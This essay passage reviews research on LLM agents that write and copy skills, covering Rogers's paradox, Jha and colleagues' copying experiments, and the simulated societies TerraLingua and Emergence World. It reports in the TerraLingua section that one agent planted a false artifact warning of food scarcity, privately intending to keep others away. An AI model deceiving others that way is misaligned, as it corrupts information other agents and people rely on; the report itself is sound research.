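The usefulness of self-written skills seems to depend on where their information comes from. In SkillsBench and FinSkillBench, models wrote skills with little to draw on beyond what they already knew, and those skills did not help overall. Voyager could run its code in Minecraft and see the results. A library that only agents write can therefore improve if a game, a test suite or a proof assistant regularly exposes mistakes. If agents only reread their own work, the library will probably contain what the model already knew, along with its errors.

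Outside feedback alone is not enough, however. The agents in SkillEvolBench got feedback from a checker but still wrote skills that did not carry over to new tasks. The check also has to include tasks that the agent writing the skill has not seen.

Layers make unchecked errors more serious. Suppose one skill in ten contains a wrong assumption, like the possible mistake about millimetres. A skill that stands alone is then sound 90% of the time, but one that relies on four others is sound only if all five are, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if the errors are independent. They may well not be, because one model could make the same mistake about units in every skill it writes. Comparing those skills would not reveal the mistake, because they would be consistent with one another.

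None of these benchmarks tests which higher-level skills fail when a lower-level one is removed. The nearest evidence comes from 30 tasks in SkillEvolBench that require several skills together. With revised skills, Claude Opus 4.5 went from five solved tasks to seven, Sonnet 4.6 stayed at eight, and Sonnet 4.5 dropped from six to five. These results don't show that agents can reliably combine revised skills, even when they start from human drafts.

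A large library can also cause problems even when each skill in it is good. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three curated skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10. These were different tasks, so the number of skills may not explain the smaller gain. But we shouldn't expect the benefits of each skill to add up when an agent saves one after every success, as Voyager does.

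The obvious safeguard is to admit a skill only if agents do better with it than without it on unseen tasks, but this takes many runs. If a skill raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, a standard statistical test needs almost 400 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Running the same tasks with and without the skill can lower that number, but few agents would use a skill often enough to justify this much testing. A widely shared skill gets many more runs through ordinary use, and maintainers of some public collections draw on that experience when they revise the skill.

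## Agents that choose whether to copy one another's skills

When agents share a skill, they also share the work of finding and testing it. In LATM, the designers decided in advance which model would make tools and which would use them. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) instead let each agent choose whether to improve its own skill, copy another agent's or do neither. Each agent earned reward only for its own tasks and used tokens for its choices. The agents often built on one another's skills, but they did not clearly outperform agents that worked alone with the same number of tokens.

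### Why cheap copying can leave a population no better off

The main reason to doubt that copying helps a whole population comes from *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988). Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves which behaviour currently works best. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which takes less effort but may give them outdated behaviour.

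1. An individual learner's payoff does not depend on what the others do.
2. When copying is rare, a copier nearly always copies an individual learner. It gets fairly recent information without paying to find it, so it does better than the learner.
3. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers. Their information gets older, and if everybody copies, nobody checks the environment any more.

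Copying therefore spreads until copiers and individual learners do equally well. But the individual learners' payoff has not changed, so the population is no better off on average than if nobody had copied. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox.

In Rogers's formulas, p is the share of the population that copies, u is the chance that the environment is disturbed in a given generation, b is the benefit of up-to-date information, and c is the fraction of that benefit that individual learning costs. If copying is free, the gains are:

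individual learner: b(1 − c)

copier: b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

The table shows the results for b = 1, c = 0.4 and u = 0.1.

| Share that copies | Individual learner | Copier | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 83% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The population does better when half of it copies than when nobody does. But at that point a copier still earns more than an individual learner, so copying keeps spreading until the advantage is gone.

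*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) reproduced the result in simulations of 1,000 agents. Its measure of how well the population had adapted settled at 0.58 whether or not the agents could copy one another without penalty. Adding a simulated AI system that learned from the whole population did not raise this measure.

A population can avoid the paradox. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, describes a "critical" copier, which tests what it copies and learns for itself if the copy fails. In the simulations of *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), the population also did better when an orchestrator chose whom each agent learned from. More generally, according to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, copying raises a population's average payoff only if it makes individual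 learning easier or more accurate.

Skills that agents can revise might meet this condition. An agent that starts from a peer's good skill may find a better one with less searching.

### Counting the cost of a copied skill

In Jha and colleagues' experiments, an agent makes two choices each round. It first chooses to revise one of its skills, observe a peer or skip learning. If it observes a peer, the skill that peer used in the previous round is added to its library, and it sees how well the skill scored. The agent then picks any skill in its library to use on a task. Thinking about these choices, carrying them out and doing the task all use the same token budget, so an agent that deliberates for too long may be unable to act.

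To measure whether copying helps, Jha and colleagues compare a population that can observe peers with an equally large one that cannot. They define the social advantage at matched cost as:

ΔJ(C) = J(social; C) − J(solo; C)

J is the average expected reward of the skills that the agents are using once the whole population has spent C tokens. C includes the tokens spent finding every skill that was later copied. Suppose that finding a skill takes 3 million tokens and copying it takes 0.1 million. Two agents spend 6 million if each finds the skill separately, and 3.1 million if one finds it and the other copies it. ΔJ(C) will be positive only if the agents use the 2.9 million tokens they save in ways that raise the average expected reward.

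Another invented example shows why the costs have to match.

| Tokens spent by the population | Accuracy of solo agents | Accuracy of agents that can copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 62% | 64% |
| 20 million | 68% | 68%, then learning stops |
| 40 million | 70% | – |

Here ΔJ is 2 points at 10 million tokens and zero at 20 million. Dividing each population's final accuracy by its total tokens would make the agents that can copy look almost twice as efficient (3.4 points per million tokens compared with 1.75), but only because they stopped learning earlier. The solo agents had reached the same accuracy with the same number of tokens.

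Recursive transmission happens when one agent revises a skill, another copies the revised version, and an agent then revises it again. For example, agent A adds a rule to the file that all the agents start with, and agent B copies A's version and adds a second rule. If B had only copied A's version, that would not count. Jha and colleagues say that a population shows recursive social improvement if it has recursive transmission and a positive ΔJ(C) over the range of costs that both populations reach.

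When agents repeatedly learn skills from one another, the skills form a lineage rather than layers, as LEGO-Prover's rewritten lemmas did. If agent B learns a skill from agent A, B's version would still work without A's file, but B might never have found the rule without A's search.

### Ten agents and 25 options

Jha and colleagues first tested copying without revision, using a standard problem called a bandit. Ten agents played for 100 rounds, choosing among 25 options. Each option had a fixed average payoff that the agents did not know, and each draw included random noise. In each round, an agent could look at a peer's last choice and payoff before choosing an option. It had 4,096 tokens for both steps and earned nothing if it ran out before choosing.

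To check that peers' choices contained useful information, the team compared solo and social versions of a simple algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). The solo version adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of options it has rarely tried, then picks the option with the highest total. The social version first uses a similar rule to decide whether to consult a peer, and which one. Over 100 rounds, the social version earned 25.7 more per agent, mostly because it found good options sooner.

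The three language models benefited differently when their agents could observe peers. The table shows the change in each model's results, with standard errors for the matched-cost comparison.

| Model | Reward per round at matched cost, ΔJ(C) | Total reward over 100 rounds | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% |
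| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% |

Each condition had only eight runs, so most of these differences are uncertain. Only GPT-OSS-20B's drop in reward per token is significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The models failed even though the options they copied were usually good. When a GPT-OSS-20B agent used a copied option and had already found one of its own, the copied option had the higher average payoff 93.2% of the time, so copying usually benefited the agent that did it. But the agents soon converged on a few good options and stopped trying the others. Suppose an agent's own best option pays 1.5 and it sees a peer earning 2.5. Copying the peer earns it 1 more per round, but if all ten agents do this, they may never try an option that pays 4.

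This resembles Rogers's argument, but in his model copied information loses value because the environment changes, while in this bandit the payoffs stayed the same. The agents had too little information rather than outdated information, because each agent had less reason to search once it could see what the others had found.

Jha and colleagues also ran a version with an effectively unlimited number of options. With access to peers, all three models again found fewer options on their own, but GPT-OSS-20B earned about 0.82 more per round (standard error 0.47) when payoffs were fixed. This gain almost disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds. So searching less does not always lower rewards in the short run, though copying seems less reliable when conditions change.

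### Two remedies that were not enough

Besides searching too little, some agents used too many tokens deciding whether to copy. Qwen3-14B agents completed a choice in 98.1% of rounds when working alone, but in 81.0% when they could observe peers. Jha and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem and applied both remedies equally to solo and social populations.

- Protected execution reserved half of the 4,096 tokens for choosing an option, so an agent could not spend its whole budget on deciding whom to observe.
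- Independent search blocked observation in a random 15% of each agent's turns. In those turns, the agent had to choose an option that it had neither tried nor seen a peer try, if any remained.

Each remedy fixed the problem it was meant to fix. Protected execution raised Qwen3-14B's completion rate by 19.5 points, and independent search made the GPT-OSS-20B populations use a wider range of options. But neither made agents with access to peers reliably better than solo agents that got the same treatment.

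The results for Ministral-3-14B show why forced searching may not close the gap. Forced searching raised the solo agents' reward by about 1.03 per round, but the social agents' reward by only 0.33. The completion rate fell by 3.6 points among the solo agents and 12.1 points among the social agents. Searching helped both groups find better options, but it made the social agents much more likely to run out of tokens.

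Jha and colleagues conclude that the models also need to weigh what they learn from peers against what they find themselves. The algorithm does this with an explicit rule and uses no tokens, whereas a language model uses tokens to reason about whom to copy. The algorithm's success shows that the peers' information was useful, but not that it was worth the tokens a language model would need to use it. Token use is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the models' total reward over 100 rounds did not clearly improve either.

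A separate experiment shows how easily a comparison can unfairly favour copying. Agents used written procedures to schedule 16 jobs with different deadlines and profits. At first, agents with access to peers could copy better procedures, while solo agents had to keep the one they started with. When the researchers let both groups obtain any of the eight procedures independently, most of the advantage of copying disappeared.

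### Skill files that agents can revise

In the bandit, agents could copy good options but not improve them. In the main experiment, they could also improve what they copied, which was skill files for IFBench, a benchmark of instructions with several automatically checked requirements, such as a word limit and a ban on commas. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-5.3-Flash, with six populations of five agents per condition. All agents began with the same skill file and learned for 49 rounds on the same 100 training examples. Jha and colleagues then measured the share of 200 unseen instructions on which an answer met every requirement.

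Agents revised their skills with OpenEvolve, a program that proposes changes to a text and scores them on the training examples. The scores came from automatic checks rather than the model's own opinion, which makes self-written skills more likely to help than they were in SkillsBench. In an earlier test with single agents, revision raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 62.6% to 68.4% and GLM-5.3-Flash's from 54.0% to 60.2%. The question was whether agents that could already improve on their own would improve more by copying.

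The table shows the difference that access to peers made, in percentage points of accuracy unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy during learning | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Final accuracy | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Accuracy at matched cost, ΔJ(C) | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Learning tokens per population | −17.3 ± 2.1 million | −1.7 ± 3.3 million |

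Neither matched-cost difference is statistically significant, so neither model met the standard for recursive social improvement. GLM-5.3-Flash agents found good skills somewhat sooner when they had access to peers, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end.

GPT-OSS-120B agents used about a third fewer learning tokens, saving $2.25 per population, with no clear change in accuracy. They observed a peer in 35.9% of rounds, often instead of revising their own skills. Part of the saving comes from the experiment's design, because the program tests every new revision on all 100 training examples, while a copied skill already has a score. This saving could still apply in practice if the copier can trust the score and has similar tasks.

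The training scores also somewhat overstated quality. Among GPT-OSS-120B agents with access to peers, the share of individual requirements met rose by 9.0 points on the training examples but by only 2.0 points on unseen ones. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because the team allowed longer answers in the final test and reused training scores during the search. Still, an agent that copies the peer with the highest training score may gain less on unseen examples than on the training examples.

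### When copying happens

GLM-5.3-Flash agents observed peers in only 8.4% of rounds, mostly near the beginning. They also improved sooner than those working alone, so a little early copying might be the best strategy. To test this, Jha and colleagues made each agent observe a peer exactly four times. One group made all four observations in the first ten rounds, and another made one in each quarter of the run. The agents still chose whom to observe and which skill to use.

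Copying worked better for GLM-5.3-Flash agents whose observations were spread out. They finished 2.4 points above those that observed early and 3.0 points above solo agents. GPT-OSS-120B's result was in the same direction, but the difference was too uncertain to count as evidence.

This is probably because peers have little worth copying at the start. For GLM-5.3-Flash, 79% of the skills copied early differed from the file that all agents started with, compared with 96% when observations were spread out. The agents that chose for themselves may have done well with early copying because they copied only when they saw something useful. However, the 3-point advantage over solo agents is in final accuracy, and it would have to hold at matched cost to count as recursive social improvement.

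### From five lineages to one or two

The agents built on one another's work. Jha and colleagues traced the ancestry of the skill each agent used in the final round. They defined a lineage as all the skills descended from a single first revision of the shared starting file.

| Measure at the end of learning | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with recursive transmission in their ancestry | 83.3% | 56.7% |
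| Lineages among five solo agents | 4.83 | 5 |
| Lineages among five agents that could copy | 1 | 2.33 |
| Average number of revisions behind a solo agent's skill | 3.67 | 5.67 |
| Average number of revisions behind a skill in a population that could copy | 3.50 | 5.57 |

In the last two rows, the chains of revisions were about equally long with and without copying, although copying spread the revisions over several authors. This may be the most revealing result, because if copying worked like the cultural ratchet, we might expect agents to pool their revisions and produce longer chains than any one of them could alone.

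Copying at random also eliminates lineages, so the surviving lineage may not be the best one. If it were, having fewer lineages might be harmless. When five agents start with unrelated skills and one agent at a time replaces its skill with a random peer's, it takes 16 replacements on average before all five skills descend from the same original. The GPT-OSS-120B populations made about 88 observations each and the GLM-5.3-Flash populations about 20. The comparison is rough because agents did not adopt every skill they observed, but chance alone could have removed many of the lineages.

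Biologists call this kind of chance loss neutral drift. Le tested it on simple word-based language models, each trained partly or wholly on text from the previous one. A calculation based only on drift came within about three percentage points of the share of rare words that survived. When the models trained only on earlier models' output, about four-fifths of the rare words disappeared within twelve generations.

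If all five agents use skills from one lineage, a bad rule in the first revision affects all of them unless someone removes it, whereas among solo agents it would affect only one. However, Jha and colleagues counted only the skills in use, and agents could keep older ones in their libraries. They also grouped skills by ancestry rather than content, even though two skills from the same lineage may contain quite different advice.

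### Groups that are only partly connected

In the skill-file experiment, every agent could observe every other agent. An older idea is that groups discover more if their members are only partly connected, because subgroups can then explore different paths before combining their discoveries. Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* with groups of six GPT-3.5 Turbo agents.

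The agents played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine items to make new ones, such as steam from fire and water. According to *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), the game has 720 items, and only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. Many items require discoveries from separate paths. In one of Nisioti and colleagues' examples, a player needs both scissors and a sheep to make wool. If every agent follows the first one to make progress towards scissors, the group may not find the sheep.

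Nisioti and colleagues compared fully connected and partly connected groups of agents. In the fully connected groups, each agent saw everyone's successful and failed combinations. In the partly connected groups, the agents worked in three pairs, and occasionally an agent visited another pair for 50 steps. The partly connected groups discovered more items over 200 steps, which matches earlier results with people and simulated agents.

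But this result depended on a copying mechanism, added by the designers, that automatically gave each agent the items its neighbours had made. When the GPT-3.5 Turbo agents had to copy discoveries themselves, they were slow to do so, and there was no difference between the two arrangements. The study therefore supports partial connection among agents that copy perfectly, but offers little evidence that partial connection helped the language models of 2024 when they had to do the copying themselves.

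*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that the connections between agents affect the variety of what they produce, even when copying isn't automatic. In its preliminary simulations, ten agents rewrote one another's stories for ten generations. The stories became more alike in every network, and did so fastest when all the agents were connected to one another.

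More recent work suggests that what agents share matters, as well as whom they share it with. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for better sharing rules in the same game. For instance, a rule could send a recipe only to players who lacked the ingredients. With the best rule, groups of ten simulated players discovered 37% more items than with standard arrangements. The gain disappeared when Colas and colleagues kept the same senders, recipients and timing but chose the shared recipes at random.

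Partial connection might also preserve more lineages of skill files, but Jha and colleagues did not test this. Their agents already copied files exactly, so the problem that cancelled the benefit for GPT-3.5 Turbo would not arise in the same form. Letting agents observe peers only in the first ten rounds led them to copy less and revise more, but their final accuracy was about the same as with unrestricted access.

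### What a different result would require

Jha and colleagues came closest to a positive result when they took the decisions away from the language models. In two further conditions, a simple rule determined in each round whether an agent revised its own skill or copied a peer's. One rule was a version of UCB, which favoured sources with high scores, and the other selected at random. OpenEvolve then picked which skill to use. Jha and colleagues compared both conditions with solo agents for which OpenEvolve made all the decisions.

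Agents that chose peers to copy from, either by score or at random, used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than solo agents, and their final accuracy stayed within about one point of the solo agents'. When resource use was matched, GLM-5.3-Flash agents with the random rule scored 1.56 points higher than the solo agents, with a standard error of 0.36. This difference is statistically significant on its own, but the team ran several such tests without correcting for their number. Choosing peers by score was not clearly better than choosing at random, possibly because copying had already made the peers' scores almost identical.

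A larger experiment could settle whether language models that make their own decisions also gain a little. Jha and colleagues observed a 0.98-point advantage for GLM-5.3-Flash with six populations per condition. The difference was not significant, but that does not rule out a modest benefit. If the true advantage were 0.98 points, a standard calculation suggests that an experiment would need about 35 populations per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

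The agents in this experiment also had unusually little to learn from one another. Each population used a single model and all its agents trained on the same examples, so they could share what their searches had found but no experience of different tasks. Mixed populations might do better, as mixed sources of skills did in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*. Agents with different tasks would have more varied skills to share, but they would also risk copying skills that don't suit them.

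Jha and colleagues list other limitations. They tested skill revision on only one benchmark with two models. The agents saw only their latest observation in full and could not change the prompts that guided their decisions. The agents also copied mostly from the peers at the top of the list, whose scores were no better than the others'. Because the order of the list never changed, the team could not tell whether the agents preferred those peers or just the first names they read. Shuffling the list would be an easy way to test this.

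It is harder to train agents to search when everyone else is copying. Jha and colleagues suggest training or rewarding agents to balance searching and copying better, and to choose peers by what they are likely to discover next rather than by their current score. Better judgment about whom to copy may not be enough, because an agent rewarded only for its own results gains little from a search that mostly benefits others.

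## TerraLingua and Emergence World: societies that add to a shared stock

Jha and colleagues' agents all worked on the same benchmark, and a program scored every skill they wrote. In two simulated societies from 2026, TerraLingua and Emergence World, agents have no set task, and much of what they write stays available to the others. TerraLingua's agents can leave only text, and they built long lineages of texts. Emergence World's agents can also add working tools to a shared catalogue, but they added only two tools across five worlds.

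Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, call a stock of this kind a "self-extensible commons". Agents write tools and skills and leave them where others can inherit and recombine them, so the population expands what it can do. Suppose one agent adds a function that measures distances on a map, a second uses it to write a route planner, and a third uses the planner to schedule deliveries, which none of the original tools allowed.

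Najarro and colleagues say only that such a commons may arise, and their paper is a perspective that reports no experiment. They also point out that agents can ignore a tool or let it lapse. A commons therefore requires both a shared store and agents that use what others have put there.

### Short lives and lasting notes

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world in which knowledge outlives an agent only if the agent shares it. The world is a 50-by-50 grid. Each run starts with 20 agents and lasts at most 3,000 time steps. All agents run on the same open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

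An agent starts with 50 units of energy and loses one at every step. It can eat food, which is scarce in most versions of the world, or take energy from a neighbour. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. It can also use some of its energy to produce an offspring with slightly different personality traits.

At each step, the agent sees the cells around it, chooses one action and can send a message to agents nearby. It also writes itself a short note, which it receives at the next step. To leave something for later generations, the agent can create an artifact, a named text of up to 500 tokens that stays in one cell for as long as its creator chooses. Other agents can read the artifact if they stand on that cell or carry it. They can also edit, move, give away or destroy it.

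One early artifact reads "Food is at (6,6)." Agents give positions relative to the cell they are standing on, so the note is correct only on the cell where its author wrote it. The cultural ratchet depends on faithful copying, but if an agent carries this note ten cells away, or copies it word for word into a guide there, the directions are wrong.

Nobody checks artifacts for accuracy either. One agent created an artifact called FoodWarning1, which falsely warned that food was scarce in the south. The agent wrote in its private notes that it wanted to keep other agents out of its way.

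The researchers compared eight versions of the world, with five runs of each. In the standard version, Core, creating an artifact uses no energy, agents see only the current step, and the prompt encourages them to explore and choose their own goals. Six of the other versions change the agents' circumstances:

- Long Memory shows agents the last 20 steps.
- No Personality removes their personality traits.
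- No Motivation removes the encouragement from the prompt.
- Creative urges agents to create and innovate.
- Artifact Cost charges 10 units of energy for each artifact.
- Abundance provides plenty of food as well as the 20-step history.

The eighth version, Inert, lets agents create artifacts but prevents them from seeing or using any artifact afterwards. This makes it the most useful comparison with Core, because it removes reuse without limiting how much agents can write.

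### Tracing which note came from which

A single run can produce thousands of artifacts, too many for people to trace by hand. The team therefore had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, infer which earlier artifacts had influenced each new one and rate its confidence in each link. The model received the existing artifacts and what the creator had seen, remembered and thought at the time. An influence could be direct reuse, an edit or a clear reference to an earlier idea. The main measurements use only links with a confidence of at least 0.7.

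For example, if an agent read three notes and combined them into a guide, the guide would have three parents. An artifact's depth is the length of the longest path back to an artifact with no parents.

In one Core run, agents built up a lineage of artifacts that no single agent had planned. It began with notes about agents' first encounters and their offers to work together. These led to shared project ideas, which agents refined. The lineage then branched into more structured texts, including a formal protocol for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. Later artifacts also used information from a separate set of notes that mapped food.

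This is a clear example of agents recombining one another's work, but the links do not all mean the same thing. An edited note is a revised copy, like LEGO-Prover's rewritten lemmas. A guide that summarises other notes restates their content, so it would survive if somebody destroyed them. A dependency exists only when a text sends its reader to another text. In one message, an agent told others to use a separate template, ContributionTemplate, when preparing contributions for a community guide. That instruction would be useless if somebody destroyed the template.

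A descendant may also oppose its ancestor. Late in one run, an artifact contained an order for all agents to report to a "command hub", and another artifact about a hundred steps later described such mandates as outdated. Under the team's definition, such a reply could still extend the lineage. Depth therefore measures how long agents kept responding to earlier texts, and is little evidence that the texts improved.

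### Output without accumulation

The table shows averages for five of the eight versions. The last column is a rough calculation, the longest lineage divided by the length of the run.

| Version | Steps the population lasted | Artifacts per agent | Links in the longest lineage | Links per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 | 10 |
| Long Memory | 755 | 2.8 | 200 | 26 |
| No Motivation | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 | 10 |
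| Abundance | 419 | 3.7 | 102 | 24 |
| Inert | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 | 2 |

The Inert populations lasted longest and produced very many artifacts in total, but their lineages stayed short. The team concludes that producing artifacts is not enough for accumulation and that agents must also reuse and extend earlier ones. The comparison with Core supports this, although the setup partly guarantees the result, since Inert agents could not see the texts they would have needed to extend.

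More surprisingly, the No Motivation agents got only the physical rules of the world and a list of actions, yet they built lineages almost as long as Core's. This is some of the best evidence that agents will build on shared texts without being told or encouraged to.

The evidence on memory is less clear than *TerraLingua* suggests. The Long Memory populations died out sooner and wrote less, and the paper argues from this that culture grows when agents store knowledge in the world rather than in a longer context. But those populations also had the longest lineages, and built them in less than half the time. A longer history may have helped agents build on earlier notes while making survival harder.

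The rates in the last column also show that links do not correspond to generations of agents. In Core, the longest lineage gained a link about every ten steps, while an agent could live for 100. Many links must therefore join texts written within one lifetime, and some may join texts by the same author. One agent's private notes mention updating its "Journal1" to day 11. If each such update counts as a descendant, an agent that kept a regular journal could produce a long lineage that no other agent ever read. Counting the different authors along each path would show how much knowledge passed between agents.

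The lineages did not help the populations survive. Inert populations outlasted Core populations by almost 600 steps on average, which the team attributes to the lighter mental load of a world with nothing to read. But Inert agents took energy from one another more often and acted together less, so the shared texts seem to have changed how agents treated one another.

### The few artifacts with many descendants

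Most artifacts had few links, but a small number had many. The team defined a hub as an artifact with more than 30 links to ancestors and descendants combined. Creative had the largest hubs, followed by Core, while Inert, Abundance and Artifact Cost had few or none. Creative's result is surprising because its populations lasted only 108 steps on average. Its agents wrote 9.6 artifacts each and largely neglected food and reproduction. However, Creative's prompt, unlike Core's, told agents to look for new ways to combine artifacts, so its hubs were partly a result of the instructions.

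Hubs and long lineages do not necessarily occur together. Long Memory had the longest lineages, but its links were spread fairly evenly. If each note revises only the previous one, the lineage can grow very long without any note having more than two links.

A guide that summarises 31 earlier notes also has enough links to count as a hub, even if nobody reads it. For a shared stock, the number of later artifacts that build on a given one matters more. That count may still reflect location as much as quality, because agents have to reach an artifact to read it, and a note beside a food source probably gets more readers than a better note in an empty corner. If most agents then build on the same few texts, the population may explore less, as copying agents did in the bandit experiment.

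The team also compared link density in each version, but this measure makes large collections look sparse, as it does with Voyager's library. Inert produced so many artifacts that its density would be low even if each one had a normal number of links.

### Dividing the work

Agents in *TerraLingua* also used artifacts to divide work. In one community, a text called trait_strategies_guide recommended that agents with high openness explore unknown areas and that conscientious agents plan efficient routes. It named agents as examples and summarised two earlier guides, one on openness and one on neuroticism. The agents chose this arrangement themselves, although their prompts had already labelled each of them with the traits the guide refers to.

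A second Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, read the agents' logs and marked signs of social organization. It found division of labour least often in Inert, at 0.21 instances per community. That fits the idea that written guides help agents keep stable roles, since agents can consult a guide later but can't look up a message they missed.

The agents mostly read texts from their own community. On average, about 41% of a community's agents read a given artifact from it, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Part of this gap comes from how the team defined communities. It grouped agents that often met, exchanged messages or gave each other artifacts, and such agents are more likely to come across the same texts.

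### How far to trust the family tree

The reliability of a 175-link lineage depends on the model that inferred the links. If each link is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 175 are correct is about 17% (0.99¹⁷⁵). Searching for the longest path makes this worse, because one false link can join two shorter lineages into a long one.

In the Inert runs, the longest lineages averaged 51 links, even though no agent could see an artifact after creating it. Some of these links may be genuine, because agents could still remember their own notes and hear about others' in messages. But agents that share a model can also write similar things independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".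 Someone who compared only the names might have concluded that 17 agents had copied the first.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was given what each creator had observed, which is better evidence than names. The difference between Core and Inert is still more trustworthy than either number alone, because the same model judged both. A stricter test would count only edits and cases where the author was logged as having read the earlier text. This would miss some real influence but would not need a model's judgment.

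TerraLingua's artifacts also can only inform a reader. One described an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents were supposed to activate to transfer 10 units of energy, but there was nothing to activate. The instructions in a later "portal" were to use the "give" action, which every agent already had. Agents could use such texts to improve their knowledge and plans, but their ten basic actions stayed the same throughout a run. By Najarro and colleagues' definition, they inherited and recombined shared items without creating any new tools. *TerraLingua* suggests code that changes the world as a next step.

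### Writing a tool and winning a vote

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents can create new tools. The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 standard tools, including tools for sending messages, publishing blog posts and searching the internet. Many tools work only in a particular place. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the platform.

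To add a tool to the catalogue, an agent goes through the following steps.

1. It submits a proposal for the tool at the town hall.
2. The agents vote. At least 70% of them must be in favour, which in a town of ten means the proposer and six others.
3. If the proposal passes, an administrator checks whether it includes code. The administrator is a language model that belongs to the platform and does not live in the town. If the code is missing, it asks the agent to write and attach it.
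4. Another of the platform's models reviews the code for bugs, security problems and compatibility.
5. The administrator makes a final check and registers the tool. Every agent can then use it at the location named in the proposal.

Agents can approve a tool before any code exists, so they may be voting only on whether the idea sounds useful. The code is then reviewed for faults. Neither step requires the tool to succeed at a real task, whereas Voyager's functions had to pass its critic's check at least once before entering the library.

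The designers strongly encouraged agents to use this process. In the prompt for every agent, they included instructions to propose new tools if it lacked the ones it needed, and to persuade others to support them. Some roles went further, such as the "capability architect", whose job was to find out what was missing from the world and design it.

### Two new tools in five worlds

Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds for 15 days, each with ten agents in the same ten roles. Four worlds each used a different model, and the Mixed world used all four. The table shows the number of new tools (the paper's indicator M11) and the share of 117 standard tools that at least three agents used (M5).

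| World | New tools | Calls to new tools | Standard tools used by three or more agents | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 6 | 72.6% | 10 |
| Mixed | 1 | 3 | 82.1% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | – | 76.9% | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | – | 56.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | – | 21.4% | 0 |

The new tool in the Claude world was phase_transition_scanner, and the one in the Mixed world was lux_v107_audit. At most two agents called each tool. Akkil and colleagues describe both as narrow governance aids that barely extended what the agents could do. Each world had only one new tool, so no agent-made tool could build on another.

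The Mixed world's only new tool was an audit tool whose name matches Lux v1.07, a new agent that the surviving residents had proposed and prepared to welcome. The tool was probably part of their plans for Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

The agents readily adopted the tools that the designers had provided. In the Claude world, 85 of the 117 standard tools had at least three users each, and in the Mixed world 96 did. This count, the M5 score, includes agents that later died and does not measure how often agents used each tool.

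The vote explains the lack of new tools in only some of the worlds. No agent in the GPT-5-mini world voted on anything, so no tool could pass. In the Mixed world, about 55% of votes were in favour, which made a 70% majority hard to reach. But in the Claude world, 98% of votes were in favour and agents passed twelve measures on the first day, so they could probably have approved many more tools.

The agents may have had little reason to want new tools, since they already had over 120, including one that runs Python code without requiring a vote. An agent that needed a calculation once could write a short script and discard it. M11 counts only registered tools, so it would miss this private code.

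The rewards may also have favoured rules over tools. Each agent has to maintain its "influence", and the prompt lists an accepted town hall proposal as one way to do so. A new rule needs only text and votes, while a new tool also needs working code and a review. The Claude agents added 32 articles to the town's constitution in the time they took to add one tool.

A tool that is used six times has to save a lot of work each time to make up for the effort of proposing, voting on, programming and reviewing it. The agents lacked the large, steady supply of similar problems that made LATM's tools worthwhile.

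### What accumulated instead

As in TerraLingua, agents in Emergence World built on one another's texts. On day 12 in the Mixed world, an agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged tool calls, with four predictions to be scored later. It cited four earlier papers by residents, including one by an agent called Kade. Akkil and colleagues call this a self-organized research programme by two agents, since both ran on Claude and nobody had told them to work together.

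Assigned roles explain some of this, though. Kade was prompted to blog about every result, and Lovely to preserve the town's shared history. The other agents had assigned roles too, so the division of labour in Emergence World is much weaker evidence of self-organization than the role guides in TerraLingua. The agents do seem to have chosen on their own to connect the papers into a series.

All these figures come from one run per world. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and present the run they considered representative. They report that the general outcome was consistent but specific numbers varied, so a difference of one tool between two worlds is no evidence that either model is better at making tools. The low total is more informative, especially because the prompts strongly encouraged new tools, but a few repeated runs could still change it.

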